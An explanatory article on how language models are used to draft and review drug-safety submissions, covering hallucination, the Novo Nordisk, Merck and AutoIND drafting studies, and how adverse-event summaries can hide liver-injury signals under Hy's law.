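# Language models drafting and reviewing safety submissions to regulators

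## What a safety submission contains and where language models enter it

Before a company can sell a new medicine, a drug regulator has to agree that its benefits outweigh its harms. Regulators judge medicines from a dossier, the full set of documents the company submits, and seldom run tests of their own. The dossier ranges from raw listings of patient data to short summaries. The company is called the applicant, and the regulator's scientist who evaluates the dossier is called the reviewer (in Europe, the assessor). Applicants also need permission before they first test a drug in people, which in the United States they request with an investigational new drug application (IND). Even at this early stage, *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) counted 61 reports of animal and laboratory studies for one IND, about 18,870 pages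 in all.

Applicants now use language models to draft submissions, and regulators use them to search, summarise and compare documents. These models are trained on large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next. Much of a dossier consists of summaries of other summaries, so the account of a harm to one patient is condensed many times before it reaches the doctor who prescribes the drug.

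### From one patient to the drug label

Most large regulators accept dossiers in a shared layout, the Common Technical Document (CTD), which they agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). *M4E(R2): The CTD — Efficacy* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) edition of the ICH guideline on the clinical parts, describes five modules. Module 1 holds regional paperwork, including the proposed label. Module 2 holds the summaries, Module 3 the manufacturing information and Module 4 the animal and laboratory studies. Module 5 holds the clinical study reports (CSRs), each a full account of one trial's design, conduct, results and safety findings.

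In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman in a trial of a new blood-pressure drug turns yellow on day 43. Her liver enzymes are nine times the normal limit. The trial doctor, known as the investigator, stops the drug and sends her to hospital, where she recovers. She had also been taking paracetamol for her back.

A trial patient's hospital notes run to many pages. The investigator copies what the trial needs onto a standard case report form, and monitors working for the applicant check the forms against the notes. The applicant's data staff then turn the forms into listings, with a row for each adverse event. An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted medical occurrence in a person given a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Under E3, the ICH guideline on study reports that FDA publishes for American applicants, each row gives the event's severity, timing and outcome, the dose, the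 patient's other medicines and a judgement on whether the drug caused the event. Coders translate the investigator's wording into a dictionary term, so that "yellow eyes, very tired" becomes "jaundice". The listing keeps both versions so that anyone can check the coding.

Next, programmers count the rows and statisticians check the counts. A complete table at the back of the CSR shows every adverse event in each treatment group, with patient identification numbers. The shorter table in the body of the report, which is the one most people will read, leaves those numbers out, and applicants may limit it to fairly common events, for example those in at least 1 percent of treated patients. Suppose 400 people took the drug and three of them, including the woman, had a serious liver injury, against none on placebo. That is 0.75 percent, so a 1 percent cutoff would leave the liver injuries out of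 the shorter table.

Such cases can also appear in the applicant's separate list of deaths and other serious adverse events, which includes even rare ones. A hospital admission is enough to make an event serious. For each event on the list, a medical writer composes a patient narrative, a brief account of the course of the illness, the laboratory values, what the doctors did and what the investigator and the applicant each believe caused it. One of the applicant's physicians normally reads it. The opinion on cause matters because E3 lets applicants shorten or omit the narrative of an event that was clearly unrelated to the drug. If the investigator blames the paracetamol, the applicant could cut the woman's narrative to two lines. FDA warns that such judgements are "inherently subjective" and may exclude unexpected events that the drug did cause, which is why the tables count every event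 regardless of its suspected cause.

The CSR brings tables and narratives together. Its writers must consider whether any serious event points to an important, unsuspected side effect. Three liver injuries against none could well be a safety signal, which is evidence that a drug may cause a particular harm and needs investigation. The investigator or the applicant's responsible medical officer signs a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the report describes the trial accurately. The synopsis at the front is limited to three pages under E3, but RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that ICH had clarified that the later M4E limit of ten pages takes precedence.

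Module 2 condenses the results of all the trials. The Clinical Summary is usually 50 to 400 pages long. It gives the location of the narratives in the CSRs and leaves the narratives themselves out, unless the applicant thinks one is critical. Applicants also often pool their trials. If three of 400 people who took the drug in one trial had liver trouble, and none of 2,600 in other trials did, the pooled rate is three in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. FDA cautions that pooling can hide real differences and asks applicants to present any trial with an unusual pattern separately. It also notes that even a single death from liver injury may be informative. In the higher-level Clinical Overview, which is about 30 pages long, the applicant interprets the evidence and argues for the proposed label. The applicant's own clinical, statistical and regulatory staff check both documents.

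No one outside the company looks at the evidence until this point. Applicants write the overview mainly for regulators, and a reviewer can follow its cross-references to the CSR, the listings and the woman's case report form, but has less reason to do so if the summaries raise no suspicion. Finally, the regulator and the applicant agree on the wording of the label, where the finding may appear as one sentence advising doctors to watch for signs of liver injury.

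### Where each side uses a model

Applicants use language models mainly to turn numbers and source documents into prose: patient narratives, first drafts of study reports and Module 2 summaries, and replies to regulators' questions during a review. The *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), an annual survey by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its national partners, records applicants using or exploring generative AI for draft submissions, technical documents and answers to queries. The entry lists the tool's name as "Confidential".

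EMA lists search across regulatory documents, information extraction, document comparison, writing support and meeting minutes as uses for language models. National agencies proposed 61 further uses in 2025. One of the main groups was drafting and summarising. Another was validation and quality assurance, where checks that a dossier is complete would fit. FDA staff have had an assistant called Elsa since June 2025.

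In the woman's case, a model might write her narrative, draft the CSR that discusses it, and summarize the CSR for Module 2. At the regulator, a model might then shorten Module 2 further for a reviewer with little time.

### How a language model writes, and why it invents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) describe two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and stores the statistical relations between tokens as numbers called weights. In fine-tuning, the developer uses labelled examples to adjust those weights for particular tasks.

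A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text. This process has no step for looking up facts, which can lead to hallucination, output that is stated as fact but is false or has no support in the source.

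Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to two causes. The first lies in pre-training. Take a model and use it as a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test this judge on a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random errors. If the judge often fails, the model must also be producing errors, at a rate bounded as follows:

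error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's failure rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a judge can learn. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked one model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

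Invented references fit this account well. Citations have a very regular form (surnames, a title, a journal, a year), which a model learns easily. But which authors wrote which title in which year is arbitrary, like a birthday, so the model can produce a correctly formatted citation to an article that does not exist.

The second cause is testing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the deduction is k points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 80 percent for a deduction of four.

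*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations for hallucination to the statistical one. The first is a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The second is that human raters, whose preferences guide fine-tuning, tend to reward answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof is less discouraging for a drug company than it sounds, because a system that always replies "I don't know" never invents anything, as Kalai and colleagues point out. The practical question is whether a model declines to answer when it should. New medicines are a hard test of this, because the training text may not contain the information needed to answer a question about a new active substance, as EMA warns.

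### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model, so that it doesn't write from memory alone. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial retrieval products and to a model without retrieval. About 56 percent of answers were wrong without retrieval, compared with 2 or 3 percent with it.

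The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so the right response was to decline. The three products answered anyway in 17, 22 and 98 percent of trials. The product with the 98 percent rate had explicit instructions to decline. More than half of its answers to these questions happened to be correct because the model remembered the facts from training, which it cannot be relied on to do for an unpublished trial. The exact rates are uncertain because do Rosario and colleagues work for one of the three vendors and 18 questions is a small set, but chance does not explain the gap between 17 and 98 percent.

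Answering short questions from one document each is also easier than working with a dossier. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, errors persist when the retrieved passages are on topic but insufficient, when documents conflict, or when the model overlooks material in the middle of a long input. The survey cites legal research tools that hallucinated in up to 33 percent of cases despite retrieval. In systems that work in several steps, a false statement in an early draft can become the source for the next one. Dossiers are already written in steps, with reports drawing on narratives and summaries drawing on reports.

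Readers can't easily tell from the prose which of a model's claims are supported. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example in which the source mentions that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the model's sentence adds that she "was arrested on March 26". The date is unsupported but reads exactly like the supported part. The paper's automatic checker, built on an older model, caught 86 percent of unsupported claims, but six in ten of the claims it flagged were in fact supported. Deleting every flagged claim removed the prison term along with the date, and on average left only 64 percent of an answer's text. In a safety summary, that repair would remove accurate information along with invented facts.

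EMA advises staff in its network to have the model use only the supplied files and quote exact sentences, so that a person can look them up. This protects well against false statements, but it doesn't help when the model leaves out a relevant sentence or the search misses a relevant passage.

### Four kinds of error

A safety document can therefore contain errors that the word "hallucination" does not cover. Four kinds of error matter, and the examples here are invented ones from the liver case.

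| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The text states something that has no basis in the source | "Liver enzymes returned to normal within a week", when nobody measured them that week |
| Distortion | The source contains the fact and the text changes it | The listing has jaundice on day 43; the narrative has day 4 |
| Omission | The text leaves out a material fact | The safety summary covers headache and cough and never mentions the liver injuries |
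| Wrong emphasis | The facts are there, but their placing or weight misleads | The liver injuries appear in half a sentence after two pages on headache |

The term "hallucination" covers the first two kinds of error, which a checker can find by comparing the text with its source line by line. Omission and wrong emphasis may leave no false sentence, so the checker has to start from the source and work out what the draft should have included and emphasized. Eser and colleagues report all four kinds of error in drafts from a single company system. People make these errors too. The FDA's guideline correctly gives the relative risk of 8 percent against 5 percent as 1.6, but then explains the figure as "8% minus 5%" instead of "8% divided by 5%".

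An error reaches the label only if both the applicant and the regulator miss it. If each misses one error in ten, one in a hundred gets through when their misses are unrelated, and one in ten when they miss the same ones. If applicants write with language models and regulators read with them, fewer errors could get through, because software can compare every narrative with every listing without fatigue affecting the results. Using models could also increase the number of missed errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) and two similar models may fail on the same items (correlated errors).

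## Drafting by companies: Novo Nordisk, Merck and the AutoIND study

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, drafts clinical study reports with a language model, and its suppliers advertise that a report now takes 10 minutes instead of 12 weeks. Merck, an American company, says its own system cuts the work from 180 hours to 80. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda tried a commercial tool called AutoIND on two of its past investigational new drug applications (INDs) and, together with the tool's vendor, published the faults that an expert found in the drafts. The savings differ widely mainly because each company started and stopped measuring at different points in the process.

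### How Novo Nordisk's system builds a report

Novo Nordisk began work on its system, NovoScribe, in mid-2023. MongoDB, which supplies the database, describes the older process in a customer story, *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*. Statisticians analysed the trial data and produced tables and figures. Writers copied the results into a report template, and colleagues checked that the document, which was more than 100 pages long, matched the tables and was internally consistent.

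NovoScribe takes over the copying and much of the wording. With the details that MongoDB adds in a second customer story, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Novo Nordisk breaks the text of approved reports into standard pieces, or snippets. One snippet might give the number of patients in each group who had a serious adverse event, with gaps for the numbers.
2. A person reads five candidate versions of a text and picks the best one, which goes into the database.
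3. The database stores each snippet with its source document, author and date. It also stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Similar passages have similar numbers, so software can find them by calculation.
4. For a new trial, the software compares the snippets with the statisticians' results and retrieves the best matches.
5. A language model (the company has used several, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT) helps to combine the snippets with the trial's own tables, lists and results, one section at a time.
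6. The system displays the source of each passage so that the authors can check it, and people then review the whole report.

Tobias Kröpelin, who leads the technical work, told MongoDB that Novo Nordisk could technically produce a report in a few minutes, but "we can't have a machine owning the document". At the time of the first customer story, NovoScribe was compiling about 30 percent of the company's study reports, and the company expected it to compile more than 90 percent by the end of that year.

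This design should prevent most fabrication, because the sentences are standard and the numbers come from tables. It gives less protection when a trial produces something unusual, such as the woman with jaundice. The library might well hold a sentence stating that adverse events were in line with earlier trials, but nothing about liver injury, because no earlier trial had any. The draft would then read smoothly, with an approved source for every passage, and someone would have to notice that the liver injury was missing.

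Louise Lind Skov, who heads this work at Novo Nordisk, told The Information, a technology news site, in February 2025 that the company had previously spent years testing chatbots on documents for regulators and found them prone to errors. Employees sometimes spent longer correcting the mistakes than they would have spent writing everything by hand, so drafting speed alone would not have shown whether the chatbots saved time.

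### What the 10 minutes cover

The published reports of savings come from three companies that each sell Novo Nordisk part of the system. MongoDB supplies the database, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) supplies the computing, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic published its own account in *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*.

| Publisher | Before | After |
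|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, first story | About 12 weeks | 10 minutes |
| MongoDB, second story | Up to 19 weeks | 90 percent less writing time |
| Anthropic | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes; 90 percent less writing time |
| AWS | Up to 15 weeks | Minutes |

R&D World, a trade publication, notes that Anthropic has also used the 12-week figure. Some of the variation is harmless, since an "up to" figure will exceed a typical one. The larger problem is that the "before" and "after" figures cover different work. MongoDB's 19 weeks include writing, reviews, rewrites and approvals, while the 10 minutes include only the software generating a draft. MongoDB says staff spend "the rest of the time" on quality assurance, but doesn't say how long that takes.

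The suppliers' other figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Twelve working weeks are about 480 hours, so a fall to 10 minutes would be a saving of 99.97 percent. Kröpelin puts the saving in writing time at 90 percent, which would leave 48 hours. MongoDB also reports that a writer used to produce about 2.3 study reports a year, and that three full-time staff now handle a workload that once needed 42. If the workload stayed the same, 42 writers produced about 97 reports a year and each of the three now produces about 32, or one every week and a half. That is still a very large saving, about 93 percent per report, and is close to Kröpelin's figure. The estimate leaves out the time physicians and statisticians spend reviewing the text.

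The headcounts also refer to different things in different accounts. MongoDB says 42 full-time staff worked on all of the company's study reports. AWS describes 40 to 50 people working for up to 15 weeks on what appears to be a single report, which three people can now complete in minutes. Both accounts may well describe the same change, in which case AWS has presented the size of the whole department as the size of the team for one report.

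Anthropic also reports that review cycles have halved. Its 2026 sales guide, *The Enterprise AI Transformation Guide for Life Sciences*, repeats the figure and credits "improved clinical accuracy". Better drafts would need fewer rounds of correction. But Anthropic's customer story says cycles shortened as the people checking the drafts "became increasingly satisfied" with them, and people who trust a system may check its work less carefully. To distinguish between these explanations, the company would have to count the errors that remain after the last round. Anthropic and MongoDB both mention positive feedback from regulators, but neither names a regulator or a document.

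Companies face strong commercial pressure to keep the checking short. Waheed Jowiya, who works on digital strategy at Novo Nordisk, told MongoDB that each day a medicine reaches the market sooner can add around $15 million in revenue. Anthropic's interest in the account has also grown, because the two companies announced a wider research partnership in September 2026 (Novo Nordisk, *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude*, 2026).

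A broader measure is the time from the last patient's last visit to the first filing with a regulator. In May 2026, Outlook Business' *Novo Nordisk turns to AI and Bengaluru* quoted a Novo Nordisk executive as saying that this had historically taken perhaps a year and a half and that AI was bringing it down "by months". A saving of months is valuable, and it is about as much as one could expect from faster report writing. Eliminating the 12 weeks spent on a report would shorten a year and a half by only 15 percent. Any further saving must come from other steps, such as data analysis and other documents.

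### Merck's 80 hours

Merck (2025) used a later endpoint than Novo Nordisk's suppliers did, counting the time until people had fully reviewed the first draft of a study report. In a press release that June, the company said this time had fallen from an average of 180 hours to 80. The software can produce its own draft in as little as five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours must be human work. Using the suppliers' endpoint, Merck could have advertised a fall from 180 hours to five minutes.

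Merck trades as MSD outside the United States and Canada, and its version of the release for those readers, MSD (2025), names the consultancy McKinsey and its AI arm QuantumBlack as partners. McKinsey describes 18 months of joint development by a team of more than 80 people. The software matches each statistical table to its place in the report and extracts the data, and then a language model writes the text. The system covers 14 required sections of the report in the disease areas where Merck produces the most reports. Merck submitted the first reports written this way in the first half of 2025 and planned to extend the system to all its late-stage drugs by the end of the year.

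Merck says that first drafts now take three to four days instead of two to three weeks. McKinsey gives the same numbers for the time to "complete" study reports, which would include later rounds of review. Merck's narrower wording fits the other figures better. Calendar time fell by roughly 70 percent but hours of work fell by 56 percent, so some of the speedup may come from more people working on a draft at once.

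Merck also reports half as many errors in drafts, in categories "such as data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography". This would be a useful result if true, because most published figures measure only speed. However, the companies that built the system did the measuring, and they don't disclose how many reports they checked, how many errors they found or who counted them. The categories also differ greatly in importance. If a draft written without the system had 90 typographical errors and 10 data errors, the system could halve the total by removing 50 typographical errors and leaving every wrong number in place. The figure also covers only drafts, not the reports that Merck submitted.

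Merck's saving of a little over half is at the upper end of what others in the industry describe. In *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI*, Buntz (2025) interviewed an executive at Yseop, which sells drafting software, who put the typical saving on study reports at about 30 percent and thought 50 to 70 percent possible. ICON, a contractor that runs trials for drug companies, also gives about 30 percent from internal experience in *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026). Deloitte (2026), a consultancy that works with Anthropic, reports that AstraZeneca saved about half the time on its first two trial protocols, the plans that set out how a trial will run. Patient narratives are shorter and more uniform, and Yseop's executive told Buntz that software could generate in seconds what used to take a writer four or five hours. That comparison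 again covers only generation, and somebody still has to check each narrative against the patient's record.

### The AutoIND study

None of these companies has published its drafts or a list of what was wrong with them. Eser and colleagues disclosed much more. They had AutoIND draft three summaries for each of two INDs that Takeda had submitted, one in June 2021 and one in January 2024. Both were for large-molecule drugs, and FDA had cleared both. One summary covers pharmacology (what the drug does in the body), one pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it) and one toxicology (what harm it does, and at what dose). All three are based on laboratory and animal studies, which are usually the only evidence of safety before a drug's first trial in people. The first IND was the one with 61 reports and 18,870 pages, and the second had 58 reports and 11,425 pages.

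Before the test, an experienced regulatory writer and an engineer used five reports from each IND to adjust the model's instructions, and excluded those ten from the scoring. For the test, software extracted the text from the report files, sorted it by section and inserted it into prompts that followed Takeda's house style. The model was a 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes described below.

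Eser and colleagues logged the time for every task, including uploading the files and extracting their text. The drafts took 3.7 hours for the first IND and 2.6 hours for the second. They compared these times with an estimate of about 100 hours of manual drafting for each IND, which gives savings of 96.3 and 97.4 percent. Takeda writers with at least six years' experience made the estimate from memory, and nobody had timed the manual work. They gave the same round number for both INDs, although the first had 65 percent more pages.

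The basic result would hold even if the estimate were well off. If the manual drafts had taken 50 hours, AutoIND would still have saved more than 90 percent of the time to a first draft. Other numbers in the paper are weaker. It gives a p-value below 0.001 for the time difference, but a significance test needs measurements of both drafting times, and the manual time is an estimate. It also reports that output rose sixtyfold, from 0.2 pages an hour to 12.1, although the hours fell by a factor of only 27 to 38. Pages per hour counts padding as output, and longer drafts probably explain the rest of the increase, since AutoIND used three to five times as many words as expert writers.

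### Scores and faults

A single regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the drafts in seven categories: correctness, completeness, conciseness, consistency, clarity, redundancy and emphasis. The writer marked several criteria in each category as 0 (not present), 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (fully compliant with regulators' expectations). Eser and colleagues converted the marks to percentages of the maximum. The first IND scored 69.58 percent overall and the second 77.85 percent. An acceptable mark of 2 out of 3 is 67 percent, so the first set of drafts was on average barely acceptable.

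AutoIND was good at copying facts correctly but poor at choosing which ones to include and emphasize, especially in the toxicology summaries, which deal most directly with harm. Correctness was above 89 percent in every summary. In the toxicology summaries, completeness was 32 percent for the first IND and 59 percent for the second, and emphasis was 6.7 percent and 37 percent. On the original scale, 6.7 percent is an average mark of 0.2, so the assessor must have marked most of the criteria for emphasis as "not present".

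The detailed comments include examples of all four kinds of error.

| Kind | Faults in the AutoIND drafts |
|---|---|
| Invention | Adverse effects where the source reported none; a relation between dose and response that did not exist |
| Distortion | Confusion of 7 and 11 hours for the onset of an effect; confusion of an increase with a decrease |
| Omission | Missing group sizes, dosing schedules, control-group results and drug levels in the animals' blood |
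| Wrong emphasis | Long accounts of methods, down to recipes for buffer solutions, beside thin results; "at higher doses" in place of the doses |

About 35 percent of the study summaries lacked essential elements of the design. Eser and colleagues conclude from the overall scores that 10 to 25 percent of the content needed revision, but the scores do not measure how much of the text needed revision. Their own list of repairs suggests much more work, since 60 to 70 percent of cases needed reordering and 70 to 80 percent needed cutting.

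The assessor also did not score the summaries that Takeda's writers had produced for the same two INDs, even though FDA had accepted those summaries. We therefore cannot tell whether human first drafts would have scored 95 percent or 75 percent. It would have been fairly easy to mix the two sets, remove the labels and have several assessors score them all. Eser and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one assessor may have introduced bias, and that two INDs from one company may not represent others.

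Weave, which sells AutoIND, and Takeda jointly funded the study, and both had something to gain from a good result. The lead author works for Weave, and the Weave and Takeda authors hold shares in their respective companies. L. Jay Stallons, a consultant whom the paper credits with the expert analysis, holds shares in neither. Despite these ties, the authors published a score of 6.7 percent and a long list of failures, which makes the list more believable. The ties matter more for the headline findings that AutoIND saved time and made no critical errors.

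### What "no critical errors" can show

Eser and colleagues defined a critical error beforehand as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance with the rules. One of their two examples was attributing a NOAEL incorrectly. The NOAEL, or no observed adverse effect level, is the highest dose at which a study finds no harmful effect, and developers often use it to work out a safe first dose for people. The other example was leaving out the dose-formulation analysis, in which a laboratory checks that the preparation given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug. If it contained only half that amount, a dose that appeared safe was half as large as intended.

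The paper reports that the assessor found no critical errors, but it also reports two errors that the definition of a critical error gives as examples. AutoIND assigned NOAELs to in-vitro studies, which use cells or tissue in a dish and so cannot have one, and it left out the required dose-formulation analysis in every case.

By the study's original definition, both INDs very likely had critical errors, though the errors may be less serious than that suggests. An in-vitro NOAEL is obvious enough that a toxicologist would probably spot it, and a missing analysis is still available in the full study report. The expert panel judged that no single error would necessarily have prevented the application from being accepted, but this test is more lenient than the original one and was applied after the drafts had been seen.

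Even if there had been none, two INDs could not establish that such errors are rare. If a share p of dossiers contained a critical error, the chance of finding none in n dossiers would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two dossiers the limit is 78 percent, so finding no critical errors in either would be compatible with critical errors in more than three-quarters of all INDs. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 dossiers without a critical error.

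Counting the 109 source reports that remained after calibration lowers the limit on critical errors to 2.7 percent per report. At that rate, about four in five INDs with 60 reports would still contain at least one critical error. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the assessor would catch every critical error. The same tool, company and assessor were involved throughout, so the true uncertainty is greater.

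### Why weak emphasis matters for safety

Problems with emphasis and length are more serious in a toxicology summary than Eser and colleagues suggest when they present them mainly as matters of polish that an expert can fix. Suppose a drug damages the livers of four out of ten monkeys at the highest dose, and of none in the control group. The doctors running the first human trial need to know this so that they can test the volunteers' livers often and stop before the dose gets that high. A draft could be entirely accurate and still spend three pages on the animals' housing, the blood-sampling method and the buffer solution before mentioning that "some liver changes were seen at higher doses".

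The missing control results make this worse. Four damaged livers out of ten are alarming if the untreated animals had none, but much less so if they also had four. A reader who gets only the first number cannot judge whether the drug was responsible, and may reasonably move on. The people who write the higher-level summaries also tend to carry forward whatever the lower-level ones emphasize. A safety signal from a clinical trial can be missed in the same way.

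An editor has to know the studies to see that the liver damage belongs in the first paragraph. Writers who draft by hand learn something about the studies as they work, although 100 hours for 18,870 pages is only 19 seconds a page, so they presumably rely on the reports' own summaries and what they already know. Someone who receives a finished draft after 3.7 hours has not done even that reading, and may never do it if the company counts the other 96.3 hours as time saved.

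### Timing the editing as well

Experiments on related kinds of writing have measured the editing step that the AutoIND study left out. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked ten medical writers to turn scientific abstracts into one-page summaries for the public. Writing from scratch took 165 minutes on average. Editing a ChatGPT draft took 115 minutes, though the difference was not statistically significant. Editing a draft from a specialised system took 98 minutes, about 41 percent less than writing from scratch. Experts who did not know how each summary was written rated the AI-assisted ones as more accurate.

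The time saved is close to the 30 to 50 percent that companies report for longer documents, and far below 97 percent, because the timing continued until the writer was satisfied. The result is limited because the writers reported their own times, the models are now old, and several authors worked for Sorcero, the vendor of the specialised system. The main limitation is that each writer had only one abstract to check against, which takes a few minutes to read. With 60 study reports, checking would take up a larger share of the work.

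Radiologists have run similar tests, in which a model drafts the description of an X-ray and a doctor corrects it. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) found that three radiologists needed 105 seconds per report with a draft and 114 without, a difference that could be due to chance. One was 27 percent faster with the drafts and another was 9 percent slower. A larger study of routine hospital use, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), found that drafts saved time without lowering clinical quality, though the researchers did not assign the drafts at random.

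Radiology researchers also score human reports alongside AI ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which clinicians rated chest X-ray reports without a perfect answer to compare them with. They accepted 70.5 percent of the unedited AI reports and 73.3 percent of the radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5 percent of the AI reports and 17.8 percent of the radiologists' reports had missed a finding. A company that saw only the AI figures might have rejected the tool without learning that the radiologists' reports had similar flaws.

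Eser and colleagues suggest that an expert can repair AutoIND's drafts either by editing the text directly or by instructing the model to change it. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods with writing from scratch, using nine eye doctors and 144 questions about cataract surgery. Instructing the model took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. If the same holds for dossiers, drafts repaired by instructing the model will have more need of another check afterwards.

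Some vendors now propose to measure a draft's quality by how much of it people change. In *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI*, Viswanathan (2026), who heads engineering at the drafting company Peer AI, points out that the industry has no standard measure and recommends "post-edit distance", the share of a draft's text that differs in the approved version. In her example, a draft states that a product remained stable for 24 months when the study had lasted 23. Correcting this changes one character out of 117, or 0.85 percent of the passage. Viswanathan recognises that such a small distance can conceal an important error, and combines it with five other scores in a weighted index, where accuracy counts for 25 percent. The passage still gets 82.25 overall with an accuracy score of 50 out of 100, and would get almost 70 with an accuracy score of zero.

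The index has no separate score for emphasis, the category in which AutoIND did worst. Post-edit distance also depends on how carefully people check. If the editor in Viswanathan's example had missed the wrong number, the distance would have been zero, a perfect score.

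## How a summary of adverse events can hide a danger

In another invented trial, 1,000 patients take a new drug for six months and 1,000 take a placebo. Adverse events affect 62 percent of the drug group and 61 percent of the placebo group, and investigators grade most of the events as mild. Blood tests show liver enzymes above three times the normal limit in 30 patients on the drug and six on placebo. Two of the 30 also have high levels of bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, and their doctors find no cause other than the drug. Both recover after stopping the drug.

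A summary of this trial might accurately read, "Event rates were similar in the two groups, and most events were mild." But the two patients meet a criterion called Hy's law, which suggests that about 20 of every 100,000 people who take the drug will die of liver failure or need a transplant.

### What two cases predict

Liver failure caused by a drug is usually too rare to appear in trials. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance document for applicants, says that a marketing application typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 people who took the drug. Most drugs that left the market because of liver damage caused death or a liver transplant in at most one patient in 10,000. FDA therefore looks for milder injuries that predict severe ones.

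High enzyme levels alone are a poor predictor. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, but this can happen with aspirin and statins, which rarely if ever cause severe liver injury. Bilirubin is more informative because the liver has a large spare capacity for clearing it, so it builds up only after extensive damage. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that 10 to 50 percent of patients died when a drug caused both liver-cell injury and jaundice. Hy's law, which takes its name from him, has three parts:

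1. More patients on the drug than in the control group have enzyme levels at least three times the upper limit of normal.
2. One or more of these patients also has bilirubin above twice the limit, with no initial sign of blocked bile flow.
3. Nothing else explains the combination, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

FDA estimates that severe liver injury occurs at least one-tenth as often as Hy's law cases. Large studies in Spain and Sweden support this figure: about 10 percent of patients with drug-induced liver injury and jaundice died or needed a transplant. For the invented trial, the calculation is

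2/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/5,000, or 20 per 100,000.

With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70 per 100,000. At the central estimate of 1 in 5,000, or 20 per 100,000, a trial with 1,000 treated patients would have only an 18 percent chance of including any cases of liver failure, so finding none is not reassuring.

An ordinary significance test would not detect the danger either, because both cases would fall in the drug group a quarter of the time even if the drug were harmless. FDA relies instead on experience with earlier drugs. It considers one Hy's law case worrying and two highly predictive, and in 2009 it knew of no drug with such cases that had later proved safe for the liver.

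Trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, produced two cases in about 1,000 patients. FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal, where the drug was sold, found fatal liver injuries. Trials of the painkiller bromfenac also produced two cases, in 1,195 patients, which suggested that roughly 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 long-term users would have severe injury. FDA approved bromfenac in July 1997 for short-term use only, but doctors prescribed it for longer. Estimates put the actual rate of liver failure at around 1 in 10,000, and the drug left the market in June 1998.

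### Five ways to lose the two patients

The simplest way a summary can hide the two cases is by omitting them. At 0.2 percent, they would fall below a 1 percent cutoff for the shorter adverse-event table, so a model that drafts the summary from that table alone would never receive them. Averages would hide them too. If the two patients' enzyme levels rose from 25 to 800 units per litre, the average for the whole group would rise by less than two units. FDA calls changes in group averages "not informative" for this reason.

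Coding can split one harm into several small ones. Because investigators word liver trouble differently, the 30 patients with high enzyme levels might appear in the complete table like this, with each patient counted once:

| Coded term | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Alanine aminotransferase increased | 9 | 2 |
| Hepatic enzyme increased | 8 | 2 |
| Aspartate aminotransferase increased | 7 | 1 |
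| Liver function test abnormal | 4 | 1 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 0 |
| Hepatitis | 1 | 0 |

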